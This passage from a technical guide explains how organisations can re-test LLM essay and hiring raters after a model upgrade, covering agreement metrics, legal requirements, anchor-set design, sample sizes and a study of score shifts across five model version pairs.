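The stricter of the first two limits applies. If two human markers agree with a QWK of 0.85, the second limit requires the model's QWK to be above 0.75. If they agree at 0.74, the second limit requires only more than 0.64, so the floor of 0.70 applies instead.

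The limits on mean differences catch problems that the other two miss. In the earlier invented example, Rater B passes on QWK, but its standardised mean difference is −0.71, almost five times the limit. In the other invented example, the new version's severity was −0.12 grades overall and −0.60 for the smaller group. If the human grades had a standard deviation of one grade, that version would pass the overall limit but badly fail the subgroup limit.

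*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) investigated notable gaps between software and human scores for some demographic groups taking the GRE. The usual limits on subgroup differences are not hard rules. In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' case studies, the testing programme accepted a question with a subgroup difference of 0.12 because the group was small and reviewers found nothing unfair in the question. It dropped another question with a difference of 0.145, where the group was large, the wording was potentially troublesome and the other statistics were poor.

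The floor is 0.70 because at that correlation the automated scores account for about half the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). This reasoning doesn't carry over exactly to QWK, which also depends on severity and spread. The floor is a convention, and nobody derived it from the harm that wrong scores cause.

ETS researchers have since proposed a measure that allows for unreliable human marking, the *proportional reduction in mean-squared error*, or PRMSE. Let $T$ be the average score that an essay would get from all possible trained markers. Then

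$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{E[(m-T)^2]}{\operatorname{var}(T)}.$$

A value of 1 means the model predicts this average perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the mean score. Nobody can observe $T$ directly, but researchers can estimate the measure if some essays have two human scores. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 0.70, or about 0.95 if automated scores will replace human ones with no other adjustment. The minimum should be nearer the top of that range when the stakes are higher.

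In one of their case studies, an upgrade to a scoring engine raised the correlation with human scores from 0.72 to 0.78 and PRMSE from 0.66 to 0.76. Both versions would have passed the traditional correlation limit, but only the new one would have met the PRMSE threshold of 0.75 that they considered suitable for that test. The measures can also conflict. Casabianca and colleagues report a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

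### Whether these limits suit language models

The 2012 limits were a response to scoring software built by ETS and others. That software typically learned from human scores of similar essays and gave the same essay the same score until its owner changed it. A general-purpose language model may have seen no scores from the exam in question and may score the same essay differently on two runs, and its provider can change it at any time. Williamson and co-authors meant their guidelines to remain usable as scoring systems change, but they wrote them for software that complements human marking in high-stakes tests, so a language model that marks alone needs stronger evidence.

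Current models may struggle to meet even the original limits without recalibration. None of the twelve models in Sunkavalli's Portuguese study reached 0.70 on either measure, and their QWKs, averaged over the five competencies, were at most 0.38. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the limit of 0.15 standard deviations on the mean difference allows about 27 points. Only Nova 2 Lite was within that limit. Some of the low agreement is probably due to the human scores, which came from practice-essay websites and are of unknown reliability. On one of the English sets, two trained markers' scores correlated at only 0.62, which is also below 0.70.

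The limits also allow a sizeable change in scores when a model is upgraded. Suppose the old version had a standardised mean difference of +0.14 and the new one has −0.14. Both pass, but scores have fallen by 0.28 standard deviations, or about 50 points on the Portuguese exam. A re-test therefore needs a limit on the change between versions as well as limits on each version's distance from human scores.

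Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that generative AI needs more extensive evidence than older scoring engines, partly because its workings are less transparent and its scores may be less consistent. The pass criteria for a re-test therefore also need limits on how much repeated scores of the same essay vary and how many essays come back without a valid score. Neither limit has an established value, so each organisation has to choose its own and record why.

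### What professional standards require after a change

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional bodies last published in 2014, are the main reference for test quality in the United States. They call for testing programmes to document the accuracy of computer scoring, to check periodically that a long-running score scale is stable, and to tell users how comparable scores are after a test is revised. They predate today's language models and have no rule about replacing one. But a programme that keeps reporting scores on the old scale after changing its rater is claiming that the scale is stable, and the *Standards* call for evidence to support such claims.

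ETS gives the clearest professional guidance that a model upgrade calls for a new test. McCaffrey and colleagues advise thorough testing after a change to any part of the scoring system. When an engine is upgraded, they recommend comparing the old and new engines' score distributions and accuracy, and checking their agreement within each subgroup. They also recommend archiving the evaluation data in case someone needs to evaluate the scoring model again.

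In hiring, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes principles for validating selection procedures, most recently in 2018, and issued recommendations for AI-based assessments in 2023. The recommendations call for fair, consistent and job-related scores, and for records good enough to support an audit. They do not set a numerical limit on how much two versions of a model may differ.

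### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies many raters as high-risk. In education, its list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes or assess the level of education a person should receive. In employment, the list includes systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates or inform decisions on promotion or dismissal. Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people.

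The high-risk duties are not yet in force for these uses. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, did not change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that Brussels has only given itself more time.

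Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For education and employment, providers do this themselves, without an outside body. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an organisation also takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use or substantially modifies a high-risk one. A university that builds an exam marker on Claude could therefore have to assess it as the provider.

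A *substantial modification* also requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can count too. The Act doesn't mention replacing one language model with another. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a change of "operating system or software architecture" as an example of something that may affect compliance. A new language model could easily affect accuracy at least as much as such a change.

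Only some upgrades therefore trigger a new assessment. The definition gives providers a good reason to plan for upgrades from the start. If the first assessment describes how the provider will replace the model, including the tests and limits each new version must meet, there is a reasonable case that a version within those limits is not a substantial modification. The Act does not settle this explicitly, but it requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which anyone relying on this reading should check.

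A second rule on changes exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate final deadline for complying. A model upgrade after December 2027 might end a rater's exemption, but here too the Act does not specify whether a new model is a significant change.

### New York City's Local Law 144

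Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law covers tools whose scores substantially assist or replace human decisions. The city's rules define this narrowly. The score must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override conclusions reached by other means.

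For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, then divides it by the highest share in any group to get the *impact ratio*. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit, although a low published ratio could help someone suing under another law. The ratio does not change if the tool becomes equally harsher or more lenient towards everyone, because the median moves with the scores.

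Neither the law nor the rules specify whether putting a new model inside an existing product makes it a new tool. If the product is still the same tool, several versions could run in turn under one yearly audit. If it is a new tool, the employer needs a new audit before using the upgrade. Treating it as new is safer because the old audit contains no scores from the new version. Audits normally use data from real use, which a new version does not have, but the rules allow test data when there is too little real data. The employer could produce test data by, for example, re-scoring past applications with the new version.

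The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But enforcement has been weak, and the state comptroller criticised it in a December 2025 audit.

### US discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and necessary. Other statutes cover age and disability. Title VI of the same act prohibits racial discrimination in schools that receive federal money, but private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination.

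The *four-fifths rule* comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 30% of men and 26% of women reach the interview stage under the old version of a rater. The ratio is 26/30, or 0.87. If the new version advances 30% of men and 22% of women, the ratio falls to 0.73, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

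The four-fifths rule is a rough screen. Smaller differences can still be unlawful if they are statistically and practically significant, and a gap in a small sample can be due to chance. The rule is also much easier to breach when selection rates are low: a gap of two percentage points breaches it only if the favoured group's selection rate is under 10%. Because the rule compares selection rates and not the accuracy of scores, a rater can match fair human scores perfectly and still breach it, or be biased and comply. A re-test for hiring therefore needs both this ratio and the subgroup limits on scoring error.

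Title VII does not require an employer to test a rater before using it or after changing it. Liability depends on how the rater affects applicants. The 1978 guidelines tell employers to check for adverse impact at least once a year. In discussing when a validation study is out of date, they mention changes in the job and the labour market but not in the scoring software. An employer that defends a new version with a study of the old one would still have to argue that the two are the same selection procedure, which is hard to do without a re-test.

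In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because disparate-impact liability is written into Title VII and does not depend on the guidelines. States are also adding their own rules. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

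Title VII limits how an employer can correct a biased version. Since 1991, it has prohibited adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a new version marks women 0.4 of a grade too low, the employer cannot add 0.4 to every woman's score, even if human markers confirm the error, because the statute has no exception for correcting a measured fault in a rater. Converting everyone's scores by the same rule does not raise this problem.

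An employer is in a better legal position if it sets its fairness criteria and compares the versions before any real applicant's result depends on the new one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a firefighter promotion exam after seeing the results by race, without strong evidence that using them would have made it liable. The Court distinguished this from considering fairness while designing a test.

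### The Workday litigation

*Mobley v. Workday* may establish how far makers of screening software are liable for discrimination. A June 2026 ruling let claims against Workday go ahead but did not decide whether its software discriminates or whether applicants can sue as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the court gave preliminary approval in May 2025 to a separate collective action over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it thinks could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

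Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and it argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the people in the age group. It also argues that the three features at issue came from two different companies, used different training data and depended on each customer's settings. None of the rulings so far requires a new test when a model changes. But the proposed classes cover six years of applications, long enough for screening software to change many times. A company facing a similar claim would need to know which version scored each applicant, and a re-test done at each upgrade would be much better evidence than an attempt to reconstruct a version the provider has since withdrawn.

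## Building a human-scored set for the re-test

Most pass criteria compare a version's scores with human scores, so a re-test needs a human-scored anchor set. Building one usually costs far more than running the models. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 scoring calls, whereas two markers who each score 500 essays at five minutes per essay need more than 80 hours in total.

### Choosing and scoring the work

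These steps adapt the advice that McCaffrey and colleagues give for evaluating scoring engines.

1. Draw the work at random from the people and tasks that the rater will score in practice. If an exam has three essay questions, the set needs essays on all three. If the essays are a few years old, check that the writers and their scores still resemble the current ones.
2. Cover the whole score range, including the top and bottom scores that markers seldom give.
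3. Take extra work near the cutscore and from small groups.
4. Have two people score each piece independently, without seeing each other's scores, the model's scores or the writer's name. Assign the work to markers at random.
5. Before anyone sees results, split the set into one part for making choices and another for the final test.
6. Keep the set private, and store the old version's scores with it.

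A separate batch of blank, off-topic and wrong-language answers can show how each version handles work that should not get an ordinary score. These answers don't belong in the averages.

Oversampling one part of the score range distorts the averages unless the analysis corrects for it. Suppose essays near the cutscore are 20% of all essays but half of the anchor set. If a new version is 30 points stricter near the cutscore and 5 points stricter elsewhere, the unweighted average shift over the anchor set is 17.5 points. Weighting each part by its real share gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points, the average shift across all essays.

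The split in step 5 matters whenever the team tunes anything. If it tries four prompts with the new version and keeps the best, that prompt's result on those essays will probably overstate how well it works on others, because it came out on top partly by luck. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats human labels as a fixed budget for three jobs: proposing candidate raters, calibrating them and choosing between them. Its experiments hold back a further block of labels to check the final choice. A team with few labels can save some by trying fewer candidates.

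### How anchors can mislead

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive model versions score machine learning research proposals. They used 48 anchor proposals (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and a wider pool of 220 chosen without regard to flaws. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, and the pool result was also compatible with no shift.

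By contrast, a team that looked only at the anchors would have underestimated how much the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 affected scores and decisions. The new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. With a score of 6 as the threshold for acceptance, the two versions' decisions differed for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool.

Running both versions on a few hundred randomly chosen, unmarked pieces of ordinary work is an inexpensive safeguard. It shows whether the shift in scores on the anchors is typical, but not which version is closer to human scores.

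Anchors can also cover too little of the scale. The old Gemma version gave all its anchors scores between 6 and 8. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 of them to convert old scores to new ones, and got

$$\text{new} = 2.5 \times \text{old} - 11.67.$$

By this rule, a proposal with an old score of 4 would get −1.67. Such a narrow range contains almost no information about the slope, so noise determined it. On proposals outside the anchor set, the rule increased the average gap between the versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The anchors included both sound and flawed proposals, so checking the spread of quality would not have revealed the problem. The team also needs to check the spread of the old version's scores.

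Deliberately including both strong and weak work is still worthwhile. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random without fixing the mix, 62% of the draws could not support their check of whether a version separates sound proposals from flawed ones. With the mix fixed, about 24 anchors were enough for a general diagnosis of a version that was working normally. That is far too few for comparing demographic groups.

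Research on AI leaderboards gives a reason not to fill the set with extreme cases. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, use "anchor" differently, to mean a reference model whose answers a rater compares with those of every other model. They tried 22 reference models and found that the strongest and weakest worked worst. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so those questions gave no information about how the others ranked. Similarly, an essay so good that every version gives it full marks can't reveal a difference between versions. A sensible anchor set therefore includes some very weak and very strong work to estimate the slope, and more work in the middle and around the cutscore, where versions are more likely to disagree about a decision.

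### Human scores as a reference

Trained markers often disagree. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) reports that the correlation between human scores in the ASAP collection ranges from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the essay question. This disagreement limits how well any model can appear to do when it is compared with human scores.

Suppose that each human score $h$ is the essay's true score $T$ (the average over all possible trained markers) plus a random error. If two markers are equally reliable, the correlation between their scores, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in $h$ that comes from $T$. The model's correlation with one marker is then

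$$r(m,h) = r(m,T)\,\sqrt{\rho}.$$

Since $r(m,T)$ cannot exceed 1, the model's correlation with a single marker cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$. If the two markers correlate at 0.62, the ceiling is 0.79. If they correlate at less than 0.49, even a perfect rater would fall below the usual minimum of 0.70. Averaging the two markers' scores raises the ceiling, in the first case from 0.79 to 0.87.

Loukina and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated essays whose true scores they knew. One automated system's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of two markers when the markers agreed poorly and 0.86 when they agreed well, although the system's scores were the same each time. Subtracting the system's agreement with humans from the agreement between humans, as the 2012 framework does, did not remove the problem.

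Both versions in a re-test are compared with the same human scores, so random errors in those scores don't systematically favour either version, but they do make real differences harder to see. With $\rho$ at 0.62, a true improvement of 0.05 in correlation appears as 0.04, with more noise around it. For PRMSE, which corrects for random marking errors, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored pieces, or perhaps 500 if the markers' scores correlate above 0.65. These pieces need to be a random sample, because a school that gets second scores only for essays on which the model and the first marker disagree will misjudge how reliable its markers are.

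A second marker cannot expose an error that both markers make. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues that human errors tend to be random and machine errors systematic, but people can share a prejudice too. If both markers penalise a dialect, a model version that does the same will look more accurate than a fairer one. Collecting more scores from similar markers won't help. Hiding names removes one source of bias, and training can reduce others. It is also worth asking people who know the dialect to review a sample of the scores.

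Markers' standards can also drift over the years, which matters when a team adds new essays to an old anchor set. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the US assessment non-profit NCIEA, describes the usual check, in which different markers rescore a representative sample of the old work and the difference in average scores measures the drift.

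### False patterns from sorting by one score

Teams often sort essays by their human scores to see whether a rater treats weak and strong work differently. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Random marking errors alone would produce a pattern of this kind, so it may not mean that the models score weak writers too high and strong ones too low.

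An essay with a very high score from one marker is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have been lucky with that marker. On average, its true score is closer to the mean $\mu$:

$$E[T \mid h] = \mu + \rho\,(h-\mu).$$

Suppose the mean is 600 and $\rho$ is 0.62. Because of *regression to the mean*, essays that one marker scored at 800 have an average true score of 600 + 0.62 × 200 = 724. A perfect rater would give them an average of 724 and appear 76 points too strict. It would appear 76 points too lenient with essays that the marker scored at 400.

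Sorting the essays by the first marker's scores and comparing the model with the second marker removes the false gap. The second marker's errors are unrelated to the sorting, so that marker's scores also average 724 in the top group. Sunkavalli did this with the four sets of English essays. On two sets, all 11 models still became stricter relative to the second marker as the essays improved. The pattern disappeared on another set and reversed on the last. The Portuguese essays had only one human score each, so Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 as upper bounds.

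Regression to the mean can also make a fair rater look biased. Suppose one group of writers averages 650 and another 550, with $\rho$ at 0.62 within each group. Among essays that a marker scored at 600, the true scores average 619 in the higher-scoring group and 581 in the other. A perfect rater would score the first group 38 points higher than the second at the same human score. This mistake is easy to make because comparing groups at equal human scores is a common fairness check. Sorting essays by one marker's scores and comparing the rater with the other marker removes this false gap too.

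The same problem arises if a team sorts essays by the old version's scores from a single run. Even if the two versions are identical, the new one will seem more lenient on the lowest-scoring essays, because some of them scored low by chance the first time. Sorting by human scores, or by a separate run of the old version, avoids this.

### How many essays a comparison of groups needs

Suppose a new version lowers scores by 20 points more for one group than for another. On the Portuguese exam, 20 points is 0.11 standard deviations of the human scores, roughly the usual limit for subgroups. To detect this gap, the team subtracts each essay's old score from its new one and compares the average change between the groups.

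A test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 times its standard error, the multiplier that Zhang and Yang use. With $n$ essays per group, a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the differences and a gap $\delta$ between the groups,

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 80 points and a gap of 20, this gives 15.7 × 16, or about 250 essays per group. With the standard deviations from Sunkavalli's five version changes, the re-test would need between about 90 and 425 per group. Scores from single runs are noisier than Sunkavalli's averages of three runs, so they would require more essays.

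| Smallest effect to detect | Essays for an overall shift | Essays per group for a gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 502 | 1,005 |
| 20 points | 126 | 251 |
| 40 points | 31 | 63 |
| 50 points | 20 | 40 |

*Standard deviation of 80 points, 5% significance, 80% power.*

With 20 essays, the paired monitor can thus detect an overall shift of about 50 points. If those essays are split evenly between two groups, it can reliably detect a gap between the groups only when the gap is about 100 points or more. The lack of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence that a version is fair.

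Small groups need oversampling. If a group makes up 10% of writers, a random sample needs about 1,400 essays to detect the 20-point gap, compared with 500 for a sample with equal numbers from each group. Extra essays from the larger group can partly make up for a shortage in the smaller one, but no number is enough if the smaller group has fewer than about 126.

These essays need group labels but not human scores, because the test compares only the two versions. That makes 250 per group practical for many organisations. If the test finds a gap, human scores are needed to tell whether the new version introduced a bias or removed one. Testing directly whether error relative to human scores differs between groups takes far more essays. On the Portuguese exam, a model's score typically differed from the human score by 153 to 180 points even after Sunkavalli removed the model's average severity.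 With a standard deviation of 160, detecting a 20-point gap would take about 1,000 essays per group.

### Missing demographic data

Many organisations don't know which demographic groups their writers or applicants belong to, and asking them directly is usually the best way to find out. The request should explain that the answers are for testing the rater and will not affect anyone's score. Younger students may need a parent's consent. The organisation should store the answers separately from the work, where neither the markers nor the model can see them. European data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity and health, so an organisation in Europe needs a legal basis before it asks.

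Some people will decline to answer the demographic questions, and they may differ from those who answer. Both model versions can still score their work. If their scores shift between versions in a clearly different way, the results for people who answered may not apply to everyone. New York City's rules for Local Law 144 require the published audit summary to state the number of people excluded from the calculations because their category was unknown.

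The alternative is to infer identity. One common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and the make-up of their neighbourhood. Errors in the labels make real gaps look smaller. If 80% of the people labelled as group A and 90% of those labelled as group B really belong to those groups, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 20 × (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 14 points, and detecting it would take about twice as many essays.

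That calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group, which is often false. A Black applicant who lives in a mostly white area and has a surname common among white Americans is especially likely to be mislabelled, and may differ from other Black applicants in ways that affect the score. Inferring identity from the essay is worse, because the labelling errors then depend on the writing the rater is scoring. Guessing also overrides the choice of anyone who declined to answer, so it is better suited to a rough check on large groups than to deciding whether a version is fair.

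### Work the model may have seen in training

Public essay collections are convenient because they come with human scores. But ASAP has been public since 2012, so a new model version may have trained on it, and its agreement with human scores could then improve on that set without improving on other essays.

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that match the test. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a common-sense reasoning test, notes that this search requires access to all the training data and can miss rephrased copies. Users of GPT, Gemini or Claude don't have that access, so they can only probe the model's behaviour.

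Sunkavalli's probe asked models to continue essays from their opening words and measured how much the output overlapped with the real text. Some overlap is inevitable because many phrases are predictable, so the probe used synthetic essays created after the models' training as a baseline. A model failed if its overlap on the real essays was more than three standard deviations above its overlap on the synthetic ones.

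Such a probe can miss exposure to near-copies. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training on altered or incomplete copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as training on exact copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tried three probes on MMLU, a public multiple-choice test. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of 513 questions, but when models were asked to fill in hidden parts of the questions, the flagging rate averaged 72.5%. These rates are too far apart for either to be a reliable count of what the models had memorised. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the questions but recalled none exactly, so a probe for exact recall would have flagged none of them.

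The remaining probe reworded 100 of the questions, and accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on average. Rewording works less well for essays, because wording is part of what the rater scores and the old human scores may not fit a reworded essay.

Researchers can also ask a model whether it recognises a piece of work, but they need to check its answer. Zhang and Yang counted recognition only if the model could supply the proposal's title. The new Qwen version recognised 29% of proposals and the old one 12%, while Gemma 3 reported recognising 36% but could not supply their titles. The recognised proposals were also older and better rated, so exposure may not be the cause of a difference in scores between recognised and unrecognised work.

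The best protection against the new version having been trained on the essays is to include work written after its training cutoff. In Zhang and Yang's study, each of the three open-weight model families shifted in the same direction on proposals from 2022 to 2025 and on proposals from 2026, after the cutoff. This is good evidence that exposure to the proposals did not cause the shifts. An organisation can make the same comparison by adding a few dozen recent essays to its anchor set at each re-test.

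Scoring anchors with a hosted model means sending their text to the provider, so the team should check whether the provider may train on it. The human scores can stay within the organisation as long as nobody uses the anchors as worked examples in the rater's prompt.

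## Comparing scores between versions: strictness and agreement with humans

In the main experiment of a re-test, the old and new versions score the same work, which humans have already scored, and the team compares the results. It is hard to keep everything except the version the same, and to distinguish a real change from the variation that appears when one version scores the same essay twice.

### Running both versions

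1. Use the same prompt, rubric, parser and settings for both versions.
2. Have each version score every essay at least three times. Alternate between the versions, so that a temporary fault in the provider's service affects both.
3. Set aside any essay for which either version returned no valid score, and report how many each version missed.
4. Average each version's repeats for each essay, then subtract the old average from the new one.
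5. Calculate the average shift, the change in QWK and the repeat noise, with confidence intervals for the shift and the change in QWK.

Sometimes the two versions cannot be run with identical settings. For example, the old version may have answered without reasoning, while the new one will reason first. A third run, with the old version reasoning too, can then separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the model. The difference between the old version's two runs is the effect of reasoning, and the rest of the change comes from the model.

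With $\bar d$ for the average shift, $s_d$ for the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ for the number of essays, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 essays and a standard deviation of 80 points, the interval extends 7 points either side of the average.

The change in QWK has no such simple formula, so the usual method is a *bootstrap*. A program draws essays at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original set. Each drawn essay keeps its human score and both versions' scores. The program calculates the two QWKs, subtracts one from the other, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The equivalence test uses the middle 90% of these differences as its interval. Calculating a separate interval for each version and checking whether they overlap is a mistake, because both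 versions tend to disagree with the human markers about the same essays. Separate intervals ignore this, so they can overlap even when the difference is clear.

Averaging the repeats usually raises agreement a little because it removes noise. If the rater will score each essay only once in real use, the team should also calculate QWK from single runs.

### Repeat noise

Repeat noise is the variation in scores when the same version scores the same essay more than once. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese collection, where each model scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, the variance of this noise averaged 1,877, a standard deviation of 43 points out of 1,000. The difference between two runs of the same version on one essay would therefore have a standard deviation of about 61 points. A 60-point drop in a student's score after an upgrade is not, by itself, evidence that the rater has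 changed.

Extra essays reduce uncertainty about the average shift more than extra repeats do. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance of the real differences between versions from essay to essay, $\sigma_r^2$ the repeat variance and $k$ the number of repeats. If both versions are equally noisy,

$$\operatorname{var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_v^2 + 2\sigma_r^2/k}{n}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_v$ is 60 points and $\sigma_r^2$ is 1,877. Going from one repeat to three cuts the variance by about a third, while spending the same money on three times as many essays cuts it by two thirds. Measuring the shift between versions requires no human scores, so a team can often find the extra essays cheaply. The team still needs some repeats to measure the noise, which can differ between versions. The noisiest model in Sunkavalli's study had about six times the repeat variance of the steadiest.

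The temperature setting also affects how much scores vary when a model marks the same answer repeatedly. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, mark answers from a university computer vision exam five times. At temperature 0, every repeat gave the same score. At 0.7, the median standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.76 points, on questions worth 11 or 12. If the old version of a rater accepts temperature 0 and the new one does not, its scores may become noisier even if their average stays the same.

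Averaging repeated runs makes a score more stable but not more accurate. If a version marks essays 189 points too low, the average will also be 189 points too low, however many runs it includes. Nine of the twelve models Sunkavalli tested met the study's standard for consistency with a single run.

### Five version changes on the same essays

Sunkavalli's study follows this design. Twelve models from four companies scored 2,377 essays three times each, except for one model that became unavailable before the English essays were scored. The Portuguese essays responded to eight exam questions and the English essays to four.

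Sunkavalli also preregistered the study, writing down six hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the main data. Sunkavalli reports the hypotheses that failed as prominently as those that held. Readers have to take this order partly on trust, because the dated record is in the author's own files and the public copy went online only after data collection.

The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. The table gives their results on the Portuguese essays.

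| Change | Severity, old → new | Shift | Correlation, old → new | QWK, old → new | 90% interval for change in QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
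| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

*Severity and shift are in points out of 1,000. The shifts come from unrounded figures.*

All five shifts are too large to be chance, according to Sunkavalli's permutation test. If two versions were equally strict, each essay's score difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flipped the signs of these differences at random many times, each time recording the largest average shift across the five pairs. Every real shift, including the 19 points between the Opus versions, was beyond the 99% limit of those random results.

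The shifts have no common direction. Sonnet became more lenient from version 4 to 4.5 and much stricter at the next release. The first change gave no reason to expect the second, a drop of 133 points, which is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

### Why correlation missed the changes

The twelve models' severities ranged from +30 for Llama 3.3 to −189 for Sonnet 4.6. This 219-point spread is an average of about 44 points for each of the five competencies, slightly more than one 40-point step. Yet Sonnet 4.6 had a higher correlation with the human scores than Llama 3.3, 0.53 against 0.50. As with the invented Raters A and B, a constant difference in strictness does not affect correlation.

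Correlation never fell between versions, and it rose by at most 0.03. A team that monitored only correlation would have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 was as good as Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better.

On the English essays, the two trained human markers' average scores on each question differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while those of the strictest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the gap between the extremes of eleven raters is naturally wider than the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'. All the models were stricter than the trained markers on all four questions.

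### The "silent drift" hypothesis

Severity shifted in all five version pairs, but no pair passed the equivalence test for QWK, and in four of the five the interval for the change in QWK excluded zero. Sunkavalli's prediction of *silent drift* therefore failed. Under silent drift, a new version would change in severity while its QWK stayed within 0.02 of the old one's, so a team that monitored only agreement would miss the change.

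This follows largely from the formula for QWK, which has severity squared in its denominator. If the human and model scores both have a standard deviation of 180 points and correlate at 0.52, moving severity from −56 to −189 lowers QWK from 0.50 to 0.34. Sunkavalli's QWKs are lower than these because they are averages over the five competencies, but the drop for Sonnet 4.6 is similar. The fall in QWK is therefore not evidence that Sonnet 4.6 became worse at telling good essays from bad ones.

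The same formula shows how silent drift could still happen. Because severity is squared, a rater 50 points too lenient has the same QWK as one 50 points too strict, other things being equal. An upgrade from the first to the second would lower every score by 100 points without changing QWK. The Llama pair comes close to this, with severity going from +30 to −40. The squares, 900 and 1,600, are both tiny compared with the variances in the denominator, which probably explains why QWK barely moved while scores fell by 71 points. Sunkavalli's result is good evidence that QWK often changes between versions, but a stable QWK doesn't show that severity is stable.

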